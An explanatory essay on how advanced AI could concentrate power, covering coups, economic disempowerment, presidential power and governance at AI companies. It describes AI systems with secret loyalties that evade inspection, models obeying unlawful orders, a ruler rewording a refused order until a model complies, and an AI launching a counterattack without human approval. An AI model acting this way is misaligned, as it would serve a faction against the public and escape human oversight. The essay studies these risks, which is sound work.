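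Organisers may choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak, which would make those methods look more effective than they are. Their success rate has also fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Mass refusal is therefore an unreliable check on rulers, though they still have reason to take it seriously.

The threat of an uprising can change how a ruler behaves even if nobody rebels. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022) that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater danger and become more autocratic to protect themselves from elites. If so, a ruler with nothing to fear from the public would lose one of the main reasons to grant it rights.

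### Why ten soldiers can be enough

Some coups have needed very few people. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. These cases seem to count against the idea that dependence on soldiers is an important check on power.

Naunihal Singh explained in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups, that most soldiers care less about who wins than about not having to fight other soldiers. Each unit therefore wants to be on the same side as the rest of the army, and has to guess which side that will be. Plotters seize the radio station to announce that they have already won. If the other units believe it, they stay in barracks and the announcement comes true. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 had tanks in Moscow, but they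 failed to convince the army that they had won. State television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from on top of a tank, and officers could see that the outcome was still undecided.

A coup needs a few people to act and many others to stand aside. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could weaken this protection by supplying the force that carries out the coup and by helping to convince everyone else that resistance is pointless.

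### Three dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups*

In Forethought's April 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledged that this was far beyond the AI available then. Models have improved a great deal since, but armies still consist mostly of people. The report identifies three features of such AI that would make coups more likely.

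AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army buys robots to replace some of its soldiers during a dangerous quarrel with a rival power. The head of state argues that they should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out an illegal order that many soldiers would have refused, even if no one was planning a coup when the army bought them.

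AI systems could also have secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. Forethought worries most about executives at AI companies. Once AI systems do most of the research that produces new models, a chief executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually the company might sell a disloyal system to the army. Inspectors might miss the loyalty, especially if the company had much better AI than they did. In an experiment that Forethought cites, researchers gave a model a hidden objective. Teams that could examine the model's training data discovered it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

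Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they are unlikely to give the public a system that can break into military networks. Access could also narrow within a company once AI does the research, because human researchers would no longer need to use the best models. An executive or official might then have the equivalent of millions of expert advisers, while few other people knew how capable the systems were.

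Each of these features overcomes possible resistance from a different group. Open loyalty replaces the soldiers and officials whose obedience a ruler would otherwise need, secret loyalty is hidden from the engineers and inspectors who might have raised the alarm, and exclusive access leaves rivals too weak to respond. The features also reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, and the army adopts those systems because no other supplier can match them.

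AI would also change what happens after a coup. A general strike can paralyse a new regime only if the regime needs the strikers. Forethought expects that a ruler with enough AI workers could replace the strikers, and later even the supporters who helped him take power.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose, using an invented figure, that each helper in a plan has a 1 per cent chance of refusing to take part, and that each decides independently. The chance that nobody refuses is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of helpers, so it falls as the number of helpers grows.

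| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

When a plan needs 500 people, at least one of them will almost always refuse, even though each is very likely to go along with it. If AI did the work of all but five, usually no one would refuse.

But one refusal may not stop anything. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion of just under 500 men whose commander told them in July 1942 that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. He offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the others killed some 1,500 people. A refusal can stop a plan if it exposes a secret, if the person refusing has a skill nobody else has, or if others follow.

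The calculation also wrongly assumes that people decide independently. If Singh is right, soldiers mostly do what they expect other soldiers to do. Suppose that on one occasion in 50, doubts spread and half the helpers refuse, while on the other 49 nobody does. Each helper still refuses 1 per cent of the time on average, but the plan now meets no refusal about 98 per cent of the time, whether it needs 500 people or five. When people do refuse, about 250 of the 500 refuse together, which is much harder to overcome than a few scattered refusals. Real cases probably fall between this example and full independence. Dependence on many people may therefore fail to stop most abuses but still occasionally bring down a regime, as it did in Romania.

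AI systems are likely to be even less independent of one another than soldiers are. Five hundred copies of one model, given the same order, will tend to give the same answer, so they amount to about one veto. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the plan goes ahead about 99 per cent of the time, however many copies it needs. The copies may differ a little because of different instructions and information, but far less than 500 people with separate consciences and families.

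This uniformity could also work against a ruler. If developers successfully trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse and he would lose his whole workforce at once. But he could restart a copy with no memory of the order and word it differently, whereas a soldier who refuses remembers the order and can warn his friends. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, he has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, unless someone else is watching what he asks.

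### Hadshar's routes without a coup

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar describes three routes to extreme concentration of power: a seizure of power, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. In a later interview there, Hadshar said that the last two matter more than Davidson thinks, though both researchers worry about all three.

The economic route to concentrated power starts with people's work losing its value. Even poor people have some power because they can refuse to work. A ruler can lock them up, but nobody can confiscate their ability to work. If AI can do every job more cheaply, they lose that power. Meanwhile, the owners of AI could turn money into labour much faster than anyone can today. A billionaire who wants a million workers has to find, persuade and organise them, but an AI company with enough chips can run more copies of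 its AI. One company or country might then outgrow the rest of the world, or be the first to claim resources in space and keep everyone else out. Hadshar calls these possibilities quite speculative.

The third route concerns what people know, which coup plotters try to control on a smaller scale when they seize a radio station. Companies and governments may conceal how capable their AI systems are. Change could be so fast that only people with the best AI can follow it. Most people might come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that made them, whether or not anyone intended this. Powerful people could also use AI to lobby each legislator individually. This route makes the other two easier, because people cannot refuse to cooperate with something they do not know about.

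In the interview, Hadshar described a scenario in the United States that combines these routes. Elections continue and everyone keeps the right to vote, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the best payments from the state, and they are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

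Hadshar expects a country this rich to share some of its wealth, though perhaps little across borders, since rich countries now give only a tiny fraction of their wealth to poor ones. But like the slave with the kindly master, people who live on payments from a government that does not need them have no way to insist that the payments continue, however comfortable they are.

### The Intelligence Curse

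In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine develop the economic argument by comparing AI to oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. One explanation is that a government funded by oil gains little from educating its citizens or keeping them healthy, since it doesn't need to tax them. Drago and Laine predict that when machines produce most of the wealth, governments and companies will likewise gain more by investing in machines than in people.

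The prediction comes with a measure. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest that a sharp rise in such figures, towards those of states that live off resources, would show that the curse was taking hold. Combining their figures with one that Hadshar gave in the interview produces this comparison:

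| Country | Share of state revenue from resources | How most people live |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% | Among the richest and best-governed people in the world |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | About a third | Nearly three-quarters on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75% | Public services, but few political rights |
| Equatorial Guinea | About 90% | Mostly in extreme poverty, under the same ruler since 1979 |

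Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it saved the proceeds in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Hadshar suggested another explanation, that Norway depends on oil much less than the worst cases do. This is probably not the full explanation, because the Congo is about as dependent as Norway and its people are among the poorest in the world. Good institutions probably matter a great deal at that level of dependence. But no country has tested whether they would survive if nearly all revenue came from one industry, as Hadshar expects will eventually happen with AI.

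A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* rightly objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions. Drago and Laine quote research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on a better comparison, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries earned similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats with oil built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

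A ruler who does not need his subjects' taxes may still look after them if he fears them. Oil revenue frees a government from depending on taxpayers, but the government still needs soldiers and police to put down a revolt, and they may refuse. AI is more worrying because it might end the need for soldiers and police too. Drago and Laine think surveillance would uncover most plots and cheap armed drones would defeat most uprisings.

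Rich democracies offer a hopeful precedent. They let pensioners and unemployed people vote, and spend heavily on them, although these groups produce little. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, suggested that people may have come to value giving everyone a say for its own sake. Hadshar replied that only a minority of the world lives in democracies, and that AI might quickly change what people believe. These governments also still depend on other citizens, most of whom have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so their principles would face a much harder test if they needed nobody's work.

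Drago and Laine propose keeping people useful for as long as possible by building AI tools that help workers rather than replace them. To suggest how long this might last, they cited measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *The Intelligence Curse*. On the trends of the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, well-defined software tasks that take a person a month. They thought breakthroughs would very likely shorten this, and progress has sped up since then. They also expected vaguer work that depends on local knowledge to resist automation for longer, and it may still do so.

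### Gradual Disempowerment

In Forethought's scenarios, people lose power because someone else takes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of society without anyone trying to take it from them.

People influence economies, cultures and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because these systems need their labour and thought. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so the economy mostly consists of people making things that other people want. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the influence people have without trying because we have never seen it disappear.

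The process they describe is ordinary competition. A firm that lets AI make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one that requires human approval, and gradually takes its customers. Workers also lose their reason to learn difficult skills, as Carvalho warned. As wages fall, people's spending has less influence on what gets produced. In the milder outcome, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they cannot afford basic necessities even though the world looks rich.

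A government could in principle prevent this through taxes and regulation. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion, and that a government funded by AI profits would have little reason to resist. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

This argument does not depend on Gordon's first premise, because nobody in it has to crave power. It also doesn't imply that a human tyrant will end up in charge, because the executives who hand their decisions to machines to keep up with competitors may be unable to take those decisions back.

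In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only the processes that make matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition, although people usually respond to new technology by organising, campaigning and fighting over it. People respond to what they think is coming as well as to what has already happened. Jedlička therefore expects a social upheaval before AI reaches the level people fear, and thinks this upheaval could redirect or even reverse the technology's progress.

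This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable. In the 2026 midterms, two candidates who had written state AI laws won their races, a small example of the opposition Jedlička has in mind. But opponents of AI would rely on votes, strikes, taxes and soldiers' reluctance to shoot them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, most of these will weaken as AI replaces people. Opposition would therefore have a much better chance early on, while the economy still needs workers. An upheaval could also help a would-be tyrant, because rulers find it easiest to get new powers in emergencies.

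### Why the old check might survive

All these arguments assume that AI will eventually replace nearly everyone a ruler needs, which may not happen. Armies buy equipment slowly, their existing suppliers resist newcomers, and many officers distrust machines they do not understand. Hadshar accepted this in the interview but did not find it reassuring. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about four years because the United States believed it was racing Nazi Germany. An army that had barely used AI before such a race would have little practice in checking AI systems for hidden loyalties. A coup also does not require a fully automated army if a few units can persuade the others to stand aside.

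Partial automation would give some people more influence than they have now. If a ruler could do without his infantry but not without the two hundred technicians who maintain his data centres, those technicians could bring him down. But he could also afford to pay two hundred people extremely well and watch them constantly. They would be like the few favourites at the top of La Boétie's chain, without the thousands beneath them.

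A ruler's opponents will have AI too, and Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had similar systems. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. But Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, software improvements alone would bring about three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be enormous. This is one researcher's guess about an event nobody has observed, and much of Forethought's case for exclusive access depends on it or something like it. Even without such a leap, a group with far more chips than its opponents could run many more copies of the same model.

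Would-be usurpers might also distrust their own AI systems. A chief executive who can hide a loyalty in an AI system has reason to worry that someone else has hidden a different one, or that the system has goals of its own. Roman emperors had similar worries about their guards. Forethought doesn't rely on this fear to prevent coups, because an overconfident person might go ahead anyway and lose control to the AI afterwards. The fear should also fade as researchers get better at making AI do what its owner wants. That progress makes an AI catastrophe less likely, but it could also make a dictator more willing to depend on AI.

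The people whose help a usurper still needs have a further reason to refuse. In an ordinary coup he can promise them ministries and money, and they can expect him to keep his word because he will need them later. If he can soon replace them with machines, they have much less reason to trust him. Generals who understood this would have a selfish reason to stop him while they still could. Some would not understand it in time, and others might join because they expected him to win anyway.

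Finally, people who already have power will defend it. Hadshar notes that legislators, judges, business leaders and voters all stand to lose if a newcomer takes control, though they can resist only if they can tell what is happening. Their resistance could be a strong defence against an AI company executive, who would have to overcome a government with an army. It offers less protection against a head of state, who already commands that army and can introduce loyal AI systems one department at a time, giving a plausible reason for each.

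## How AI could weaken the checks on a government

A head of state who brings AI into government one department at a time may never need to break a law to gain power. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), argues that American presidents could use AI to gain unprecedented power while staying within current constitutional doctrine. His argument depends only on AI that already exists or probably will within a few years, not on superintelligence or robot soldiers.

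### Friction as an unwritten check

Rozenshtein starts from *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), in which the historian Arthur Schlesinger traced the growth of presidents' power to act alone, from George Washington to Richard Nixon. Technology drove part of this growth. Abraham Lincoln used the telegraph to direct the Civil War from Washington, and later presidents used radio and television to speak to voters directly.

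Presidents have to work through other people. Lincoln could telegraph orders to General McClellan, but McClellan could ignore them. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. The federal bureaucracy has nearly three million employees, and a president can personally follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Officials settle the rest, and they may delay an order, misread it or never hear of it.

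*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains how government employees act as a check when they refuse unlawful orders or expose abuses, though no constitution lists this among its checks. Officials may refuse an unlawful order because the law protects them for refusing, and because a later president's prosecutors might charge them for obeying. Employees who spoke up exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of prison, and agencies will want it to keep their secrets.

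Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could remove such limits. The evidence for them varies.

| Mechanism | Old limit | What AI would change | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and ended | Constant AI attacks would justify permanent emergencies | Long emergencies are documented; AI's part in them is a forecast |
| Near-total enforcement | Officers could pursue only some offences | Software would find them all | Large-scale targeting is documented; total enforcement is a forecast |
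| Saturation of public debate | Messages took staff and time | Personalised messages would cost almost nothing | Leaked documents describe it in China; it is a forecast for the US |
| Secrecy around opaque systems | Overseers could question whoever decided | Nobody could explain the decision | Secrecy and opacity are documented; AI launching attacks by itself is a forecast |
| Direct presidential control | One person could not supervise millions | A model would apply the president's preferences everywhere | The legal authority is documented; the model is a forecast |

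### Emergency powers

American courts usually defer to a president who invokes an emergency. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, and later the forced removal of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Rozenshtein thinks the constitutional system could tolerate such deference because the emergencies ended. AI might cause one emergency after another, since it helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. In one scenario, the president responds to a 48-hour attack on power grids and banks by monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. Nobody dismantles these systems afterwards, so the government's powers grow with each attack.

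More than 40 national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein spoke, and the oldest dated from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end one early only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

Rozenshtein's examples included Donald Trump's tariffs, which relied on a 1977 emergency law. Four months later the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the law does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority added, quoting a 1952 opinion, that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

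So courts do not always defer, but this ruling might not stop the president in Rozenshtein's scenario. The Court held that Congress had not given the president its power to tax, but the same law expressly lets a president investigate and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, which is close to the financial screening in the scenario. Courts are also slow. The ruling came ten months after Trump raised a tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and then to 125 per cent the next day.

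### Enforcing every visa overstay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people have entered a country on temporary visas and 500,000 have overstayed. Officers have time for 20,000 cases a year, so they ignore 96 per cent of the overstays and probably start with people who have committed serious crimes.

The president then orders the immigration agency to build a system that compares everyone's travel, address and financial records and opens a case against each person it flags. If it classifies 99 per cent of people correctly, it finds 495,000 of the 500,000. But it also flags 1 per cent of the 9.5 million people who did nothing wrong, or 95,000. About one in six of its 590,000 cases is against an innocent person.

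In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have to ration their resources. The Constitution also tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Rozenshtein points out that once software ends the shortage of resources, a president could claim to be permitted, or even required, to enforce everything. But Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases. For example, someone who overstays a visa by a year and then leaves generally cannot return to the United States for ten years.

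Rozenshtein suggests that equal protection and due process might even favour the software if it treats like cases alike and makes fewer mistakes than officers do. Due process would still be an obstacle, because the 95,000 innocent people need a chance to show that their records are wrong. Hearings and detention places, rather than detection, would then be in short supply, and a government in a hurry would want to shorten the hearings.

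ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, already has parts of such a system. The data company Palantir built it a platform called ImmigrationOS, which combines government and commercial records and ranks people for removal, from visa overstayers to violent offenders, according to Jacobs in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) describes another Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps possible targets and scores how likely each person's address is to be current. Sworn testimony indicates that officers also use it to find areas with many targets. The Department of Homeland Security describes ELITE as a source of cleaned-up address data and classifies it as not "high impact", which exempts it from stricter federal rules on risk. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*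 that the government never published the privacy assessment required by law.

A president may prefer ranking people to pursuing all of them, because enforcing the law against everyone would also punish the president's own supporters. A government that knows about every offence but punishes only some can spare its supporters and threaten everyone else.

Officials also share information through such systems. Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* describes an agent who created records on eight people who had watched immigration arrests in Maine and whom he considered potential threats. One record led officers at the Canadian border to stop a woman they had never met. A person made these entries, not an algorithm, but the shared database allowed the officers to act on his suspicion.

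Courts have had trouble containing the Medicaid data that ICE received. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that the transfer to Palantir came to light in a lawsuit by Democratic states. A judge had limited which health records ICE could receive, and ICE was under orders to delete the rest. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people*, a later search found that six users still had a copy.

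### Saturating public debate

The First Amendment protects citizens' speech from the government, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not restrict the government's own speech. Rozenshtein finds nothing in the case law that limits how much the government can say. In a scenario set in 2027, Congress investigates a presidential scandal and the White House responds with millions of AI-written messages. A parent in Ohio reads that the investigation threatens police funding, alongside fake local crime figures, while a law student next door reads that it violates due process. Leaked documents describe a similar system, built by the Chinese company GoLaxy, that monitors millions of posts a day and generates personalised replies.

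The law offers more resistance than the lecture suggests. In the scenario, officials also get social media companies to bury news of the investigation. Officials may ask companies to do this, but the Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that they may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Congress also regularly bans agencies from spending money on unauthorised propaganda, though its auditors can report a breach but not punish it. Sending more messages also does not necessarily persuade more people, as the AI industry's donors found in the 2026 midterms.

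### Secrecy around opaque systems

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls secret military AI a "double black box". The inner box is the AI, whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is official secrecy. Congress depends on the executive for intelligence, the state secrets privilege keeps evidence out of court, and judges decline to rule on many military questions because they consider them political. A committee that got past the secrecy could once question the person who made a decision, but if an AI made it, the committee might find that nobody knows the reason.

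Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system takes about a second to decide to counterattack, and within three minutes it has disabled foreign air defences and destabilised the attacker's own grid. A human officer learns of this at 3:51, the president hears at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from CNN. The scenario fits awkwardly with the rest of the lecture, because the president loses control too, and power passes to whoever wrote the instructions that authorised the system in advance.

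Two court cases in 2026 tested how far judges will defer to the Pentagon on military AI. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that judges in Washington upheld the designation two to one, citing the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. A month before that ruling, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation, made under another law, as unlawful retaliation for the company's views.

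According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with that conclusion because the law it was applying concerned what Anthropic did, not why. Unless a higher court disagrees, the Pentagon can drop a supplier whose model might refuse an order, even if the supplier has good reasons.

### Direct control of officials

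The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that the president must control everyone who exercises that power. Rozenshtein thinks such control was never practical before AI. The White House could now train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and require officials to check every memo against it. Staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct its mistakes. Officials could then treat the model's output as the president's view even on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits and organic food labels.

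The closest precedent is modest. In early 2025 DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, used an open-weight model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to emails about their jobs. Rozenshtein later said he did not know how far the effort went.

Changes in the law have weakened checks on government faster than AI has. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause, and overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The majority quoted Madison, who told the first Congress that officials should depend on the president, and the president on the community. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling turned a duty to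 execute the laws into a licence to defy them. The Court did not remove every protection, and on the same day it let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her job while her case continues, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026).

Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) notes that the power to fire officials is only part of a larger and less studied question about the president's right to direct them. A president who can fire officials for disobeying still has to find out who disobeyed, and AI could help with that.

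In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that a model could reliably predict what a president wants. After American forces struck a suspected drug boat a second time in September 2025, Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein suspected that Trump would have approved it, and conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. Goldsmith also objected that officials learn from deliberating with one another and bring up facts the president did not know.

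Rozenshtein replied that the model would matter least for such prominent decisions and most for the many minor ones that no political appointee is watching. He said that even a 10 per cent increase in executive power would be important. That claim is much easier to defend than the lecture's talk of complete control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch.

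In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects a bigger change from a model that uses information from every agency to advise the president directly. Most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. A model advising the president might also flatter its user, and Gordon thought flattery had ruined good princes.

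### Rozenshtein's remedies

Rozenshtein is more confident about the problem than about the possible remedies. Congress could require its own approval before agencies deploy powerful AI, make emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, require that a person take part in critical decisions, and rebuild its own technical staff. An independent inspector general could examine secret systems, and developers could design government AI to follow the law.

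The president could veto these laws or interpret them narrowly, and the person in the loop might approve whatever the machine recommends. Under *Slaughter*, the president may also be able to fire an inspector general without cause if the inspector general exercises executive power. Rozenshtein's most ambitious proposal was for judges and scholars to reconsider the unitary executive theory, but the Supreme Court strengthened the theory eight months later.

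### The case against friction

An unelected official who can quietly ignore a bad order can also ignore a good one. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that freeing officials from the president does not make them answer to the people, and often just makes them more subservient to Congress. Officials can also use their discretion cruelly. An officer who spares one visa overstayer because her child is ill can pursue another because he dislikes her accent. This kind of discretion is why Sparks and Jayaram thought automated government could reduce domination.

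Software can also give officers new people to mistreat. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes a Florida police force that used an algorithm to list likely offenders. Officers then visited them at random and fined them for things like overgrown grass. A former officer said the policy was to make their lives miserable until they moved or sued. Much of the harm came from the officers' discretion in dealing with the people listed. A lawsuit stopped the programme in 2024.

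Automated decisions can leave better records than human ones. A clerk may never write down the real reason for a refusal, while a computer system can store its data, instructions and outputs. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could fund a presidential model on the condition that it keeps such logs. But records help only people who can see and understand them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending, even though it acknowledged that the tool was opaque. Estonia gives citizens access to nearly all government documents, which they can use to contest decisions.

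AI could strengthen the other branches too. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could report to congressional committees in real time or comply automatically with court orders, and whether legal AI could help citizens defend their rights. Automatic compliance would be an improvement. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. But the executive buys and runs these systems, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to choose obedient ones unless the law requires otherwise.

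## Limits that AI companies set on themselves

Where no law applies, AI companies decide what their systems may do and who inside the company has the final word. Some founders worried about this early on. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two founders of OpenAI, emailed a third, Elon Musk, to object to his terms for turning their non-profit laboratory into a business. They warned against any arrangement in which he "could become a dictator" if he wanted to.

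OpenAI (2024) published its exchange with Musk in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while he was suing the company. The selection favours OpenAI, but it includes Musk's side of the argument. Musk wanted to own more than half the shares, be chief executive and appoint four directors, while his co-founders would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew, until he had about a quarter of the influence.

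Brockman and Sutskever feared that as the company got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), Musk would keep his control "despite current intent to the contrary", which is Trenchard's argument about temporary commissions. They did not accuse him of lying about his intentions. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They also admitted that they had not objected earlier because they were thinking about their own shares. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he left OpenAI the following February.

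These founders understood the danger and wanted to guard against it. What happened to their safeguards and their competitors' is therefore a good test of Gordon's fourth premise, that limits fail unless someone is able and willing to enforce them.

### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI's original safeguard was its board. In November 2015 Sam Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. By 2019 the founders had concluded that donations could never pay for the computing power they needed. They created a company that capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, and put it under the non-profit's control. As Fortune (2023) explained, the board could dismiss the chief executive if, for instance, it thought he was commercialising dangerous AI too fast.

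On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

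The board had full legal authority, and nobody broke a rule to defeat it, but it controlled little that the company could not rebuild elsewhere. Musk was partly right about the power to leave. One researcher's departure would have changed little, but a threat by nearly all of them to leave decided the matter. The board also made it hard for anyone to take its side, because it never identified a clear public rule that Altman had broken.

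A law firm's review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, and found that his conduct had not required his removal. The employees may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. Whatever the employees' motives, the board could not remove a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor wanted to keep.

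In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, were examining the plan, and former employees and others campaigned against it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. Under the arrangement completed that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business and appoints its directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. The arrangement also removed the limit on investors' profits.

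The 2025 agreement is stronger than the old arrangement because state officials outside the company can go to court over it. It still has two weaknesses. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, much as the same nobles filled all of Venice's separate institutions. OpenAI could also ask for new terms, and a critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if it did so if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing at a good price.

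### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public cannot sue under it even if the company harms them. Anthropic itself thought the form was not enough, because it permits directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

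Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect directors, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. The company had promised that the trust would elect a majority, and the business ethicist Ewan Kingston judged that it had "kinda" done so.

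The arrangement became more complicated when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many other shares the company issues. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

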